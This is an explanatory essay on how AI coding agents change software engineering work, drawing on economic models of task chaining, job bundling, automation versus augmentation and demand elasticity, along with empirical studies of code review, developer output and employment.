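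The firm that wants an export button can use the formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing the code takes 60 minutes by hand. The agent gets the code right 90% of the time, and checking it takes 10 minutes, so the augmented step takes 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.1 minutes. Writing the tests takes 8 minutes by hand. The agent gets them right 95% of the time, but checking them also takes 10 minutes, so the augmented step takes about 10.5 minutes. If the firm considers each step separately, it should give the code to the agent and the tests to a person.

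Chaining the steps changes the result. If the agent writes the code and then the tests, and the engineer checks once at the end, the two steps together take 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95), or about 11.7 minutes.

| Arrangement | Writing code | Writing tests | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | Manual | Manual | 68 minutes |
| AI on both, checked separately | Augmented | Augmented | 21.6 minutes |
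| Each step in its cheapest form | Augmented | Manual | 19.1 minutes |
| Chain | Automated | Augmented | 11.7 minutes |

The engineer still writes the tests faster than the agent does when the time to check the agent's work is included. But if the engineer writes them, someone has to check the code first, and that check is the slow part. Moving from the third arrangement to the fourth changes the tests from manual to augmented and the code from augmented to automated, although the agent is no better at either step. Whether AI automates or augments a step therefore depends partly on the steps next to it.

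The effect can be strong enough that using AI saves time even on steps it does badly. In an example by Demirer and colleagues, AI succeeds at the second of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person could do that step quickly. Chaining all three steps still takes less than half as much time as giving each one to the person or the AI, whichever does it best (15.6 units of time against 35.4). This is because the first step is slow for people and easy for AI, and the second step connects it to the final check.

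The order of steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows with the same four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. When the easy and hard steps alternate, no chain is worth forming, and the fastest plan uses no AI. When the easy steps are adjacent, the firm chains them and the total time falls from 28 units to about 24. Requiring a person to approve the export button's code before anyone writes tests would have an effect similar to alternating the steps, because it would put a human check in the middle of the chain.

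Improvements in AI can also have little effect at first and then a large one. In another of their examples, raising AI quality from 0.5 to about 0.92, where 1 means it never fails, cuts the cost of two steps from 14 to a little over 10. Above that level, chaining the steps becomes worthwhile, and the cost falls to about 4.5 by 0.99. A firm could see modest returns from several generations of coding agents and then reorganise its work because of the next one.

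All of these results depend on the final check catching earlier errors. For the export button, the engineer would have to spot a security fault in the code using tests that may not cover it. Demirer and colleagues point out that even if longer chains take longer to check, chaining still saves time when the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take by itself. For the export button, the chain no longer saves any time if the engineer also has to read the code and that adds more than about six minutes to each attempt. Reading unfamiliar billing code can easily take longer than that.

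### Do the chains exist?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model using O*NET, the US government's database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, and a catalogue of 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, from the American Productivity & Quality Center. To identify the steps AI does now, they used labels that Anthropic made from conversations with Claude. The reliability of those labels is uncertain.

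AI steps sit next to each other, forming chains, more often than they would if the steps were in random order. But the average run of AI steps is only 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, so most AI use consists of single steps.

When similar tasks were compared across occupations, controlling for differences between types of occupation or work, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if AI also did the task just before or after it. Tasks two places away made no measurable difference, which fits with chains being short.

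Finally, Demirer and colleagues tested whether AI does less of the work where the steps it could do are scattered. It did in the business processes, but they found no statistically detectable effect in O*NET. They attribute the difference to the quality of the data on the order of steps. Practitioners recorded that order for the business processes, but O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks into a sensible order.

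That makes the O*NET results less secure than they look, although they held up under ten different prompts, and the same method recovered much of the order of processes whose order was already known. Using a database of a whole occupation is also a problem for software engineering, because engineers often go back to earlier steps, so their tasks have no single order.

The business processes have a different weakness, which is that they had no AI labels of their own. Demirer and colleagues gave each step the label of the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of steps ended up marked as done by AI. The findings are also correlations, and they could arise because companies keen on AI introduce it in neighbouring steps at the same time, even if a shared check saves nothing.

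The tests can't confirm the distinction between automated and augmented steps either. Anthropic's labels describe how a person and Claude worked together in a conversation. Some steps have the automated label even though the next step is manual, which is impossible under the model's definition. Demirer and colleagues therefore merged the two labels and counted both as AI. Their evidence supports the claim that neighbouring steps affect whether AI does a step, but it cannot show which steps people check.

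### Code review as the bottleneck

If freed time improves an engineer's other work, firms that adopt coding tools should produce more or better software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 300 million work events, including saved code, completed tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

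Firms adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the changes at firms that had just adopted one with the changes at firms that had adopted earlier, later or not at all. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that the firms would have followed parallel trends without the tools. They argue that buying software involves security checks, legal approval and pilots, and that how long these take plausibly has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The assumption would fail if, for example, well-run firms both approved tools faster and improved faster anyway.

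| Outcome after adoption | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished issues and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

Engineers record a piece of work as an issue and close it when the code has gone live, so finished issues are closer than lines of code to what the firm's customers receive. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished issues, well below the 30% gain in lines of code. Bigger issues would hide a rise in output, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and they found no change.

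For agents, they trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The engineers' time moved to the remaining tasks, as the focus mechanism would predict, but at least some of it went into correcting the agents' code. In Gans and Goldfarb's terms, the quality of the machines' work was too low for the firm to get the full benefit.

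Coding was also a small part of the work before agents. If it takes 11% of an engineer's week, as in the DX study, coding 30% faster with agents saves about 2.5% of the week, or one hour in forty. So small gains in finished software would not be surprising even if review had stayed the same.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but their estimate for engineers was less precise and is compatible with a fall of up to 13.8%. The result is therefore weak evidence that engineers' jobs are safe. The study also measures average effects at the firm level, which could hide a shift from junior to senior staff.

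Agents have improved since March 2026, and the study is being updated. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November version with 445 million events from 655 firms up to August 2026. Based on a much earlier version covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, Jellyfish announced that code quality did not seem to be suffering, so the heavier reviews are a later finding.

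*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) suggests a similar pattern among individual developers, with larger gains. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The rise in releases is still much larger than what Chen and Stratton found for finished issues, perhaps partly because they measured whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools.

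According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for the coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows the team down any more, and that the bottlenecks are now verification, review and security.

It is less clear that agents' code is worse line by line. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents' contributions to popular open-source projects with human ones and found that the agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line and had security weaknesses no more often. Results varied widely by agent, however. Compared with human changes, the odds that a project later reversed a change were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. People may also have given the agents easier, better-defined tasks, which would make their code look better. Even if each line is fine, agents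 produce so many lines that review can become a bottleneck. Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of the other groups' and waited longer for a first review.

Review might not stay a human task. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now do everything review is for, including finding defects and spreading knowledge through a team. It calls it unstable to let agents write code while people must still read all of it, because this slows delivery and gives only an appearance of assurance. If an agent reviews the code, the human check moves to a later step in the chain, and writing, testing and review are all automated. Many organisations in the LeadDev survey already relied on agents for review.

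This case is weakest on knowledge. Reviewing a colleague's change teaches the reviewer how the program works, and an agent's summary does so only if someone reads and understands it. A team that gives up review would lose some of that understanding, leaving less expert work for the focus mechanism to apply to. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analysed a sample of engineers' blog posts and Reddit threads, concludes that an agent's effect on software is decided in review and depends on the team's expertise and how it organises reviews. Opinions collected online can show what engineers believe about review, but not how well it works. Still, the conclusion agrees with Chen and Stratton's data that the agent's coding skill does not by itself determine how much a firm gains.

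### Redrawing the job

So far the engineer's job has kept all its tasks except those that were automated, but firms can also move tasks between jobs. Demirer and colleagues model this as a tradeoff between two kinds of waste. A firm that gives several tasks to one person pays for all of that person's skills even during simple work, while a firm that splits the tasks among different people pays for the time it takes to hand the work over. Their example is a university professor who wipes the board at professorial pay because finding and instructing someone lower-paid would take longer than wiping it.

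An agent can change whether the firm needs a junior engineer for the export button. Again using invented figures, suppose that without an agent the design takes one hour of the senior engineer's skill at $60 an hour, and the code takes four hours of skill at $40 an hour. Explaining the design to a junior engineer takes the senior engineer another two hours. With two people, the firm pays the senior engineer for three hours and the junior engineer for four, or $340 in all. One person would need both skills and would cost $100 an hour for five hours, or $500, so the firm keeps the junior engineer.

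Now the agent writes the code, and someone only has to check it, which takes an hour and requires skill worth $20 an hour.

| Situation | Two jobs | One job |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, two-hour hand-off | $340 | $500 |
| Agent writes the code, two-hour hand-off | $200 | $160 |
| Agent writes the code, one-hour hand-off | $140 | $160 |

With the agent, having the senior engineer do both costs less, and the junior's job disappears. If the agent also drafts the explanation of the design and halves the hand-off time, splitting the work into two jobs becomes cheaper again, though the junior's job is then an hour of checking. AI can thus make jobs broader or narrower, and Demirer and colleagues say that their theory does not predict which will happen. The model also adds up skills as if they never overlapped, which they admit is a simplification. A senior engineer who designs billing systems can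 usually check billing code too, so the single job is more attractive than it appears in the table.

Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that automation splits a job when the machine has a standard interface that lets anyone pick up where it left off, and tends to widen a job when operating the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. A coding agent could do either. The work can leave the engineering team if a billing analyst can get a working button by describing it in plain language, but it will probably stay with the engineer who built the billing system if a good request depends on knowing how that system stores refunds. Gans also finds that AI can change the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by making it easier for one worker to pick up another's work.

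This makes it harder to measure how AI has affected software engineers. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans warns that studies that treat occupational boundaries as fixed can miss much of the effect on workers. Gans expects these boundaries to move quickly in software as firms separate oversight, client contact and technical work. The new job can depend on a skill that mattered little in the old one and no longer require the skill that used to justify the wage.

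Redrawing the job may also benefit the person who keeps it more than everyone else. In the example, the senior engineer who takes over the checking moves from a $60 job to an $80 one and can reasonably say that the agent augments senior engineers, but the junior engineer has no job on the project. In Gans's model, too, protecting the bundle of tasks in the top job can save that job while the less expert role that used to include the automated task disappears.

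## The case that one worker's automation is another worker's augmentation

The same agent left the senior engineer with a redrawn job and the junior engineer with no place on the project. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) make such differences their main objection to the distinction between automation and augmentation, writing that "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." Their paper, *The Turing Transformation*, replies to Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" that when a machine copies a skill only a few well-paid people have, it can open their line of work to many others.

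### A scarce skill and a common one

They adapt a model of Acemoglu's. Making a product takes two tasks, and output equals the smaller of the two amounts:

output = min(task 1, task 2)

Ten units of task 1 and four of task 2 therefore make only four units of the product. Every worker can do a unit of task 2 in an hour, but only skilled workers can do a unit of task 1 that fast. The rest, called "generic" workers, are so slow at task 1 that a firm would lose money by hiring them to do both tasks. Each worker has two hours to sell and can earn an outside wage in self-employment.

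Suppose there are two generic workers for every skilled one, and the outside wage is 0.2 units of the product an hour. A skilled worker who spends an hour on each of the two tasks produces 1 unit. Her pay is between 0.4, the least she would accept for two hours, and 1, her entire output. The generic workers work outside and earn 0.4 each over the same two hours.

The firm could instead put the skilled worker on task 1 and a generic worker on task 2. But splitting the work loses some output, because people learn from doing both tasks and two people have to coordinate. If this scope loss is 40%, the pair produces 1.2 units instead of 2. After paying both the outside wage, the firm keeps 0.4. It would keep 0.6 from one skilled worker doing both tasks at the outside wage, so it hires only skilled workers.

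Now an AI can do task 1 at a cost of 0.3 a unit. A worker spends both hours on task 2, which after the scope loss yields 1.2 units, and the AI's share of the work costs 0.36. That leaves 0.84, whether the worker is skilled or generic, so firms can hire all three. If workers receive everything left after the AI is paid for, then:

total pay = 2 × workforce × (1 − scope loss) × (1 − AI cost) = 2 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.52

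| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Each generic worker | 0.40, outside the sector | 0.84 |
| All pay in the sector | 0.40 to 1.00 | 2.52 |
| Income of all three workers | 1.20 to 1.80 | 2.52 |

Total pay in the sector rises from at most 1 to 2.52. Part of that increase replaces the 0.4 that each generic worker gave up to join, but the three workers' combined income still rises from at most 1.8. A skilled worker who earned 1 loses 0.16, and each generic worker gains 0.44. The AI has only taken over an existing task without creating new ones, which is what defenders of the distinction between automation and augmentation most distrust.

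Acemoglu's version has no generic workers. With a workforce of 1, the formula gives 0.84, less than the 1 that a skilled worker produces by hand. Agrawal and colleagues point out that firms would then have no overall gain from switching, but the option to switch would still strengthen their position in wage negotiations, so skilled workers' pay could fall even if no firm installed the machine. Pay need not fall even in this version. With a scope loss of 0.35 and an AI cost of 0.1, the formula gives 1.17, and the skilled workers could gain as well.

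In the model, whether AI leads to a trap or a transformation depends heavily on how many people outside the skilled occupation could do the rest of its work. With the original numbers, if skilled workers had been earning the full 1, the AI raises workers' combined income only when there are more than about 0.36 generic workers for each skilled one.

### What the gain depends on

The most important assumption is that workers capture the gains. Agrawal and colleagues reason that once firms want every worker, workers become scarce and can demand more than the outside wage. If firms could instead hire everyone at 0.2 an hour, the three workers would earn 1.2 between them and the firms would keep the other 1.32. The generic workers would earn the same as before, and a skilled worker could lose more than half her pay.

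The AI's supplier could take the money too. If it raised its price from 0.3 a unit to about 0.67, a generic worker would again be left with 0.4. The three economists call it an open question whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to do this. The question is relevant to coding agents because a few companies make the strongest models.

The model also places no limit on demand. In the example, the sector makes 3.6 units where it used to make 1, and customers buy all of them at the old price. If the price fell instead, the gains would shrink, and some would go to customers.

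The skilled worker's loss is less certain than it appears in the table. She still produces 1 when she does both tasks by hand, which is more than the 0.84 she adds alongside the AI. If firms competed for her and the product's price stayed the same, she could keep working by hand and lose nothing. Her pay falls only if firms use the AI as a threat, abandon the old way of working, or sell so much more that the price drops.

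### Taxi drivers and call centres

The paper's clearest example is London's taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost value because of navigation apps. Most had studied for three or four years to pass the licensing test. In the model, navigation is the scarce task and driving is the common one. Digital maps, together with apps that match drivers to passengers, let almost anyone with a car do similar work. Agrawal and colleagues compare the roughly 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in the United States in 2018 with Uber's drivers, who number more than ten times as many.

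The comparison counts people rather than hours, so someone who drives only on Saturday nights counts as much as a full-time cab driver. It also does not show whether the newcomers earn more than they could have elsewhere, which the model requires for them to gain. It does show that the cab driver would be right to call the map automation and the Uber driver would be right to call it augmentation.

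Call centres are harder to classify. An AI at a software support line suggested replies that staff could use or ignore. Although this sounds like augmentation, Agrawal and colleagues treat it as automation because the best staff were already good at working out the right answer. Average productivity rose by 14 to 15%, and by 34% for novices, according to Quispe and Xu's summary of the research. The best staff hardly improved, so they lost some of their lead over colleagues. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would call this an expertise-levelling technology.

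Technology that augments some workers can also hurt others. Computers and the internet were augmenting in Brynjolfsson's sense because they did things that people could not do, yet they mostly helped well-educated workers and reduced the share of middle-wage jobs. Agrawal and colleagues concede that many people would call computers automation, and they do not insist on either label. They advise AI researchers to look for skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. They suggest that AI that writes code may already be doing this. If so, making well-paid engineers easier to replace could be good for workers overall, provided that other workers receive the savings.

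### The billing analyst's button

In the export-button example, the scarce task is writing code, and the other task is knowing what the spreadsheet must contain. If the billing analyst sends the request to the agent, the agent automates the engineers' task and augments the analyst.

The firm differs from the model, though. The analyst is not a generic worker, because she has spent years learning how the invoices work, and the engineers may know less about refunds than she does. The engineers' skill also has several parts. If someone still needs to check that the analyst's button doesn't let customers download each other's invoices, the senior engineer keeps a scarce task and may have more of it to do. The junior engineer, who was paid mainly to write the code, is closest to the London cab driver. Employers do seem to want fewer juniors. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How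 employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of agents has grown.

Scope loss could also be high in software. When tax rules change, the analyst may not be able to repair the export, leaving the work to an engineer who didn't write it or ask for it. In the model, raising the scope loss from 0.4 to 0.7 cuts each worker's pay to 0.42, barely above the 0.4 that generic workers earned outside. Maintenance would then use up most of the analyst's gain.

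### Who succeeds with a coding agent

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 gives some evidence of who can do the analyst's work. An AI model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

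This is roughly the division of labour in the model, where the machine does the scarce task. But the data do not support the assumption that everyone is equally good at the remaining tasks. The study also rated each user's expertise in the specific task, regardless of job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can specify the rules a reconciliation script must enforce and catch the month-end case it gets wrong.

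| Outcome of session | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates compare users in the same broad occupational group, in sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the rate for each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the rate for people in software jobs, and managers did slightly better than people in software jobs.

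If the pattern holds outside this sample, the people who gain from automated coding are those who know a field well but could not program. That group is large but smaller than the model's whole workforce, so the gain in total pay would also be smaller.

The measurements could exaggerate the role of expertise. The same AI model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so someone who writes precise requests and says clearly when the result is right could score well on both. Anthropic suspects a similar problem with its result for managers, who may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. The company could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. The comparison between occupations also does not show that people in other occupations could do an engineer's job, because a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses and an engineer's change to a live payment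 system each count as one success.

### Engineers in each other's languages

Engineers can also gain from the automation of other engineers' skills. A developer who works in Python rarely writes professional code in Rust, because learning a language takes time. Quispe and Xu tested whether agents lower that barrier, using the public GitHub records of 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first saved change that named Claude as a co-author, and compared early adopters with developers who had not yet adopted it.

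In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages than expected, compared with an earlier average of 0.9, which is below one because it includes months with no public work. They also started using 1.2 languages that were not in their earlier records, about four times the usual rate. The increase in active languages fell to 0.7 two months later and approached zero by the second half of the first year. Developers who had worked in only a few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range.

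The first Claude change may itself be in a new language, which would raise the number of active languages. When Quispe and Xu excluded every change co-authored by Claude, the number still rose by about 1.7. Some of the remaining changes may have had AI help that left no trace, so this does not prove that developers were coding in the new languages unaided.

A harder problem is that people choose when to adopt. A developer who has decided to build something in Rust might install Claude Code because she doesn't know Rust, in which case the project caused the adoption. Quispe and Xu say their checks cannot rule this out and call the results associations. They also studied only people who kept using the tool for at least five changes, which excludes those who tried it once.

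They distinguish a developer's *production frontier*, the languages in which she can deliver working code, from her *skill frontier*, the languages she knows, and claim only that the production frontier has moved. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) supports this caution. In its randomised trial with 52 developers, AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations instead of delegating the work. The Python developer who delivers a Rust program may therefore need the agent for the next one too. The Rust specialist faces more competition, but the GitHub data don't show what happened to any specialist's pay.

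### Tools built outside the engineering team

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviews include many cases like the billing analyst's. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that employees in sales, operations and finance were using coding agents to build tools that once needed a developer. Of the roughly 100 programs that Anthropic's researchers could categorise, about 80% automated tasks that someone had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or drafting meeting notes, and 20% replaced existing software.

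The new software mostly took over clerical work. A finance employee who builds a script to tidy her department's spreadsheets may gain without taking work from an engineer, because the firm might never have paid one to write it. If she used to tidy the spreadsheets herself, she has automated part of her own job and may be glad of it, but if an assistant did, she has automated part of the assistant's job.

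One case from the interviews fits the optimistic version of the argument especially poorly. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to write their own queries in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of databases. AI augmented executives who were already at the top by automating a skill of lower-paid workers, and that skill lost its value to the employer.

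Faisal notes that the interviewers chose companies for variety, so the proportions cannot represent the whole economy. Anthropic was also studying its own customers, which left out companies that had tried Claude and given up. Managers may be more willing to describe new tools than lost jobs. The GitHub study has a related weakness, since both its authors had ties to GitHub, which sells coding tools. Outsiders cannot easily check this kind of work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use, and that the labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. Anthropic has let three outside research groups design studies of its data, though it ran the data collection itself.

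### From one worker to workers as a group

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right about the labels. Whether the firm's coding agent automates or augments work depends on the worker, and the analyst, the junior engineer and the senior engineer would each give a different answer. The labels are useful when applied to a particular worker. The junior engineer can ask whether the agent now does the task that justified their wage, and the answer matters a great deal to them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson could accept most of this, since their expertise-levelling category already allows for it.

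The larger claim that such trades can be good for workers overall has much less support. Agrawal and colleagues say only that their model and examples make it plausible. The studies of coding agents show that more people can produce software, but none of the results here cover what those people earned afterwards. A billing analyst who builds ten useful tools may get a rise, or may just have to maintain them for the same pay.

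It is also unclear whether agents favour less skilled people, as the call-centre software did. Quispe and Xu cite a model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that can only assist people mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, while AI that can work autonomously mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Some of the Claude Code data fit that prediction. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. The gap remained within each kind of work. An agent might therefore let the analyst write software for the first time and still increase the advantage of a colleague who knows the invoices better.

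The outcome for workers as a group also depends on who is counted. Faisal reports that many of the companies Anthropic interviewed had cut back on contractors, particularly offshore ones. If a finance team in Ohio builds a tool that its employer would once have ordered from a contractor in another country, the firm's payroll records would show the finance team's gain but not the contractor's loss.

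## The case that demand, not the tool, decides the effect on workers

Whether the finance team's gain outweighs the contractor's loss depends partly on how much firms' demand for software grows once it is cheap to make. Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that the effect of AI on labour is a property of the economy, so nobody can determine it by examining the tool.

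Tadepalli accepts that the task model separates automation from augmentation clearly, but he objects that we can use the distinction to predict what happens to workers only if everything else in the economy stays the same. When a tool makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it, sometimes so much more that the industry needs more workers than before, even though each unit takes less labour. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

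Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Tadepalli treats expanding what workers can do as a feature of a tool, but argues that whether their skills become more valuable depends on what customers then buy. He concedes that the economists' framework allows for this, but complains that it is missing from their rhetoric. One of the economists' examples is a search tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions, and they acknowledge that its effect depends on whether the patent office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners.

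### Fertiliser and cash machines

Fertiliser raises a farm's output without taking over any of the farmer's tasks, so in the task model it augments labour. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a more productive farm sector needs fewer workers. The history of farming is an imperfect test of this mechanism, because tractors and harvesters also automated farm work. The mechanism is still sound, and it also makes pay fall in Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage formula when production shifts only slowly towards cheaper tasks.

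Cash machines led banks to employ more tellers for a while. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that a transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. The United States had 31 machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000, and the average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13. Even so, teller employment had no prolonged decline between 1970 and 2010. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, it grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

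Oks quotes Autor's finding that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Two-thirds of 1.4 is about 0.93, so the new branches replaced most of the lost teller jobs but perhaps not all. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, but deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches in those years, and some of them would have opened without ATMs.

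Then customers started banking on their phones. The number of bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. The Ford School's figure for 2010 is higher because it includes part-time staff. Tadepalli points out that nobody designed the iPhone to imitate bank staff, and he thinks it would be classified as a pro-worker technology.

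That last step is open to dispute. An economist could reasonably call mobile banking automation too, because a customer who deposits a cheque by photographing it is using a machine to do what a teller used to do. But changing the label would not help much, since cash machines automated the tellers' main task and the jobs survived. The jobs went when mobile banking removed the reason to visit a branch.

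### From output per hour to hours of work

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition under which a more productive industry employs more people. Suppose a tool multiplies output per hour by A. If wages stay the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, purchases grow by a factor of A^ε. Each hour now produces A times as much, so the hours needed are A^ε ÷ A, or:

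hours of labour, compared with before = A^(ε − 1)

For a tool that doubles output per hour (A = 2), this gives:

| Elasticity of demand | Price | Purchases | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

A better tool increases hours of work if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and reduces them if it is below 1. Bigger improvements have a larger effect in either direction. If the tool quadruples output per hour, hours halve at an elasticity of 0.5 and double at 1.5.

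This is Tadepalli's argument in algebra. A can rise because a machine took over half the tasks or because the worker got faster at all of them, and the hours are the same either way. Bessen's main historical example is cotton. Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as many hours of work. Population and incomes also grew, so lower prices don't explain all of the extra demand.

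### What the formula leaves out

A has to measure finished output, which is easy to get wrong in software. The study of GitHub developers that found a 30% rise in releases also found that agents raised lines of code eightfold. With A = 8, hours would nearly triple at an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by almost two-thirds at an elasticity of 0.5. With A = 1.3, they would rise by 14% or fall by 12%. The 1.3 figure is closer to what customers receive, because review and other bottlenecks keep much of the added code from being released. It is also at the top of the 15 to 30% range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for most experiments in real workplaces. Whether agents create or destroy engineering jobs, the effect so far would therefore be fairly small.

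The formula also relies on competition to lower the price. If a software company with few rivals doubles its engineers' output and cuts its price by only a quarter, then at an elasticity of 1.5 purchases rise by 54% and hours fall by 23%. If it keeps the old price, hours halve at any elasticity. A dominant supplier of coding agents could have a similar effect by charging so much that software hardly got cheaper. This matters less for programs that firms write for themselves. A firm that wants an export button uses its own engineers' time to build it, so any saving goes directly to the people deciding what else to build.

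Finally, extra demand creates work for people only if machines don't do the whole job. Bessen notes that full automation has been rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. Others declined because people stopped wanting the service, as with telegraph operators. The formula also leaves out this kind of loss, because it changes only the price and keeps customers' wants fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two software-related examples, the homework service Chegg and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, which both laid off staff after AI reduced demand for their services.

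### Compilers, programmers and developers

Most of the coding that software engineers once did by hand is already automated. The first programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly. In the 1950s, they began to use compilers, which translate something closer to algebra or English into machine code, and people at the time called this "automatic programming". IBM's FORTRAN, released in 1957, let scientists write formulas that a compiler turned into machine code. This was automation by the task model's definition, and it was nearly complete, since hardly any programmers write machine code today.

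The occupation grew anyway, from near zero American programmers around 1950 to millions today, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, who also say that the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold. They contrast this with farming, where people's appetite for calories limited demand. We can't tell from these figures how much of the growth in programming came from compilers, because computers also became vastly cheaper. Compilers are also more dependable than agents. Programmers rarely need to read the machine code a compiler produces, but somebody usually still has to check an agent's work, at least where mistakes are expensive.

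The way official statistics divide software work helps to test the demand argument. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes programmers as people who turn developers' and engineers' designs into instructions a computer can follow.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2024 | 121,200 | 1,693,800 |
| Projected change, 2024–34 | −6% | +16% |
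| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |

The figures for developers' jobs come from O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, and the pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. An older edition of *Computer Programmers* gave 294,900 programming jobs for 2016, so the occupation shrank by almost 60% in eight years. Some of the decline may reflect changed job titles, since programmers' and developers' duties overlap in some businesses. But the bureau says that programming work "continues to be automated" and expects some of the more skilled tasks to move to developers.

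Both occupations serve the same growing market for software, so demand alone can't explain why one of them shrank. Programmers mostly carried out other people's designs, the part of the work that better tools and cheaper suppliers could most easily take over, while developers also decided what to build. The figures therefore support Tadepalli's argument for software work as a whole, where employment grew as tools improved. But which tasks the tools would take over mattered a great deal to anyone choosing between the two occupations in 2016.

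### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a sandwich of three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has compressed the middle layer. They think the outer layers will stay thick because both depend on people understanding the code, the business and the setting in which the code runs.

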